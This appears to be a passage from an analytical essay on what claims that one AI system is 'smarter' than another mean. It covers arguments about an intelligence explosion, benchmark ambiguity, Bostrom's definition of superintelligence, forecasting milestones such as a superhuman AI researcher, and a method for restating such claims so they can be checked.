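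The last objection is partly about what "intelligence" means. Thorstad asks anyone who accepts the figure of 33 million to say in what sense of "intelligence" it is true, and why intelligence in that sense should bring a proportionate ability to design AI. He mentions Chollet's learning efficiency as one way to quantify intelligence, but an advocate of an intelligence explosion who chose that measure would still have to explain why learning more efficiently makes a system better at designing AI.

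Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of equivocating between intelligence and design capacity. To support the proportionality thesis, which concerns intelligence, Chalmers observes that a small difference in design capacity between Alan Turing and an average human led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average human designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems, so the example concerns design capacity rather than intelligence.

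Chalmers could avoid the equivocation by speaking of design capacity throughout. But Thorstad points out that the example would then no longer support the thesis, because Turing's machines may have had no design capacity at all, and the gap between Turing and an average human was arguably not small. The example is also a single case from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. These objections undermine the evidence for premise 1 of the version with G and H, but they don't show that the premise is false.

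A common reply to the point about ideas becoming harder to find is that the supply of researchers could grow even faster than the difficulty. Ord sets out a model of this kind. Let A be how efficiently AI systems use computing power and C the amount of computing power, so that the amount of AI labor is C × A. The rate at which A improves is then

δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

where δ is the productivity of each researcher, λ reflects how much extra researchers add despite duplicating one another's work, and β reflects how quickly ideas become harder to find. If C stays fixed, growth accelerates whenever λ is greater than β. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, for example, the exponent is 1.2, so doubling A multiplies its rate of improvement by about 2.3.

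The model shows that diminishing returns alone don't prevent an intelligence explosion, but bottlenecks still might. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines a debate in which skeptics argue that researchers must test ideas in experiments that need a lot of computing power, so more researchers would add little without more computing power.

Even if the model is right, the result could consist of ever more AI researchers who are each no better than a human one, which is why Ord calls it a labor explosion. One reader commenting online on *Summary*, a synopsis of Thorstad's paper, replies that having orders of magnitude more intellectual labor from AI than from people would still matter a great deal in practice. That seems right, and an argument about labor is easier to state, because we can count the human researchers whose work a system does without choosing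 a conception of intelligence. But concluding that AI will be far smarter than people requires the further premise that more labor leads to smarter systems.

### Benchmark scores and skill at AI research

Informal versions of the argument often start from the latest benchmark scores:

1. Each new leading model is smarter than the one before.
2. A smarter model is better at AI research.
3. So each new leading model is better at AI research than the one before.

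The argument is valid if "smarter" means the same in both premises. The following table shows how well each meaning supports them.

| Meaning of "smarter" | Premise 1 | Premise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher general factor score | Supported, for a fixed sample of models | Likely if one ability underlies the scores |
| Better on benchmarks | Well supported | Plausible, but benchmarks underrepresent judgment |
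| Greater success across all environments | Undetermined without a reference machine | Doubtful, because simple games count most |
| More efficient at learning skills | Supported by scores on unfamiliar games | Plausible, but not shown |
| Better at AI research | Needs its own evidence | True by definition |

The conclusion doesn't follow if premise 1 is taken from the second row and premise 2 from the last, even though each premise is then well supported. A model could gain ten points on a benchmark index by getting better at well-defined problems while remaining poor at choosing which experiment to run. Epoch AI found this kind of gap when it tried leading models on its own work.

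*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with the idea that recursive self-improvement increases a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks.

Recent evidence from Anthropic shows how much the link between the two rows matters. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, reports that METR spent 11 weeks studying the company and estimated that a composite benchmark score for its models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, at about 29 points a year instead of 15. Other assumptions about test difficulty gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

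The estimate of 1.9 supports premise 1 in the benchmark sense. Only the guess of 80% connects that estimate to AI research, and METR stressed that the guess was very uncertain. METR also judged that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the detailed evidence. So the report gives some reason to think AI systems are speeding up AI research, but the size of that effect is less certain than the benchmark trend.

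### Bostrom's definition of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model, similarly defines superintelligence as being much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

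Saying that a system beats people by a wide margin in almost everything is close to a claim of dominance, so we can call such a system smarter than people without deciding how to weigh mathematics against persuasion. Supporters of most conceptions would agree. A supporter of the skill-efficiency conception might disagree if the system had needed enormous amounts of training, but counting the learning of new skills among the domains could resolve that objection.

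The word "virtually" makes the definition easier to satisfy but weakens what we can infer from it. Consider this argument:

1. A superintelligence greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains.
2. Designing AI systems is a domain.
3. So a superintelligence greatly exceeds people at designing AI systems.

The conclusion is probable but doesn't follow, because AI design could be one of the few exceptions. Replacing "virtually all" with "all", as in Good's definition, makes the argument valid but excludes a machine slightly worse than people at judging poetry. For an argument about a particular danger or benefit, it is safer to state directly that the system excels in the domain that matters.

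Bostrom's definition also can't rank most pairs of systems, such as two current models that aren't superintelligent, or two superintelligent systems that each outperform the other in some domains.

A list of domains in which a machine outperforms people doesn't provide a unit for measuring growth in intelligence, so it can't define what "a thousand times more intelligent" means. According to Thorstad, Bostrom models the rate at which intelligence changes as the quality-weighted effort put into improving a system, divided by the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. On one version of the model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months. An argument that predicts superintelligence from this model therefore needs a separate numerical measure of intelligence, and a premise that a machine with a high enough score on it would outperform people in virtually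 all domains.

### A developer's claim and a buyer's choice

A developer that calls a release its most intelligent model is usually comparing it with its own earlier models. This is easier to justify than a claim to have the most intelligent model in the world, because a new model often does at least as well as its predecessors on everything the developer tests. When it does, the developer doesn't have to decide how much each task should count. If the new model is better at coding but worse at writing, the developer should state the tasks and weights behind the claim, or say only that the model is better at coding.

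Readers often draw a further conclusion:

1. The new model is the developer's most intelligent.
2. A more intelligent model copes better with unfamiliar work.
3. So the new model will cope better with unfamiliar work than the old ones.

If the support for premise 1 is benchmark records, "intelligent" refers to task capability in that premise, but premise 2 is most plausible when the word refers to skill efficiency. The developer is well placed to repair the argument. It knows what its models were trained on, so it can compare them on tasks none of them was trained on, which outsiders can't do with confidence.

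A buyer who knows what work the model will do may not need the word "smarter" at all. Suppose a firm is choosing between two models to check batches of invoices. Model A costs $2 per batch and makes a serious mistake in 10% of batches, while model B costs $6 and makes one in 5%. If a mistake costs $50 to fix, A costs an average of $7 per batch and B costs $8.50, so the firm should choose A. B is the better choice if a mistake costs more than $80. At $100, for example, A costs an average of $12 per batch and B costs $11.

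A higher position on a general index is weak evidence compared with a trial on the firm's own invoices. The index is more useful to a buyer who can't run a trial or doesn't know what work will come up over the next two years. That buyer could also write some new tasks and count the corrections each model needs before its work is acceptable. This roughly tests skill efficiency and doesn't require a view about what intelligence is.

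### Milestones instead of "smarter"

Some forecasters avoid these ambiguities by predicting when AI will reach a named milestone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses three that are relevant here:

- Automated Coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts it.
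- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): roughly, a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

The definitions of SAR and TED-AI come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues published on November 10, 2026. All of them now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. They give a 35 to 65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the member of the group who expected SAR soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change.

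SAR is a version of task capability where the tasks are AI research and the threshold is the best human team. When the imagined company chooses between the two teams, it decides how much coding counts relative to choosing good experiments, so nobody else has to set those weights.

People can recognize when a forecast is wrong if it names a milestone and a date. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked the numerical predictions in their scenario *AI 2027* and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts a prediction of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as correct because an AI system scored 35 out of 42, which met the gold-medal standard. It also counts a prediction of AI "smarter than any human"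 by the end of 2025 as missed, but this forecast is vaguer and so harder to grade. The verdict is reasonable if "smarter" means better at everything, but a defender of the prediction could dispute it by choosing a narrower meaning.

Milestones can still be hard to check. Companies are unlikely to face the choice that defines SAR, because they can employ human researchers and use AI at the same time. Researchers could approximate the choice by giving the same projects to an AI-only team and a human-only team, but they would have to agree on which projects to use and how to judge the results.

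AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* compared SAR with one person instead of a team. The system had to do AI research as well as the world's top AI researcher, but faster and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. A later milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher, had to exceed SAR by twice as much as SAR exceeds an automated version of a typical researcher at an AI company. That definition again requires a scale on which we can compare the sizes of gaps.

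Comparative measures can also help estimate when a milestone will be reached. One of the methods behind the November forecast extrapolates how much each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index speeds up AI research, and gives a date of July or December 2027 for SAR, depending on its assumptions. METR's time horizons are harder to use this way. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

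A milestone is a less general measure. It can't rank two models that both fall short of it, or two that have both passed it. Reaching SAR also wouldn't establish that AI was better than people at medicine or diplomacy. Ord notes that progress may level off in fields with no clean way to grade a system's answers automatically, and *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) treats the transfer of gains from AI research to other domains as an open question. Going from SAR to TED-AI therefore requires the kind of correlation that Chalmers described between G and H. The November forecast has the advantage of giving the two milestones separate dates and probabilities, so a reader can accept one forecast and reject the other.

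### How to restate a "smarter than" claim

Anyone who wants to check a comparative claim can restate it in six steps.

1. Specify the two systems, including the version, reasoning effort, tools and harness.
2. Write down the conclusion that the claim is supposed to support, and name the ability that this conclusion depends on.
3. Replace "smarter" with that ability in every premise. If the evidence is about a different ability, add the link between them as a premise of its own.
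4. List the tasks and conditions. If one system doesn't lead on all the tasks, state the weights too.
5. Decide whether the claim is about order, the size of a gap or a threshold. A claim about size needs a unit, and a threshold needs a standard of comparison.
6. State what result would show the claim to be false, and who will check it by what date.

The argument that Claude Fable 5.2 will speed up AI research more than GPT-6 Astra because it is smarter needs "smarter" to mean better at AI research. Fable 5.2's lead on a benchmark index supports this argument only if we assume that the index predicts research skill. A checkable version of the claim is that, given the same 40 unpublished research questions, budget and harness, Fable 5.2 will produce more results that independent reviewers accept than Astra will by March 1, 2027. If Astra produces at least as many, that prediction is false,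 regardless of how either model scores on the index.
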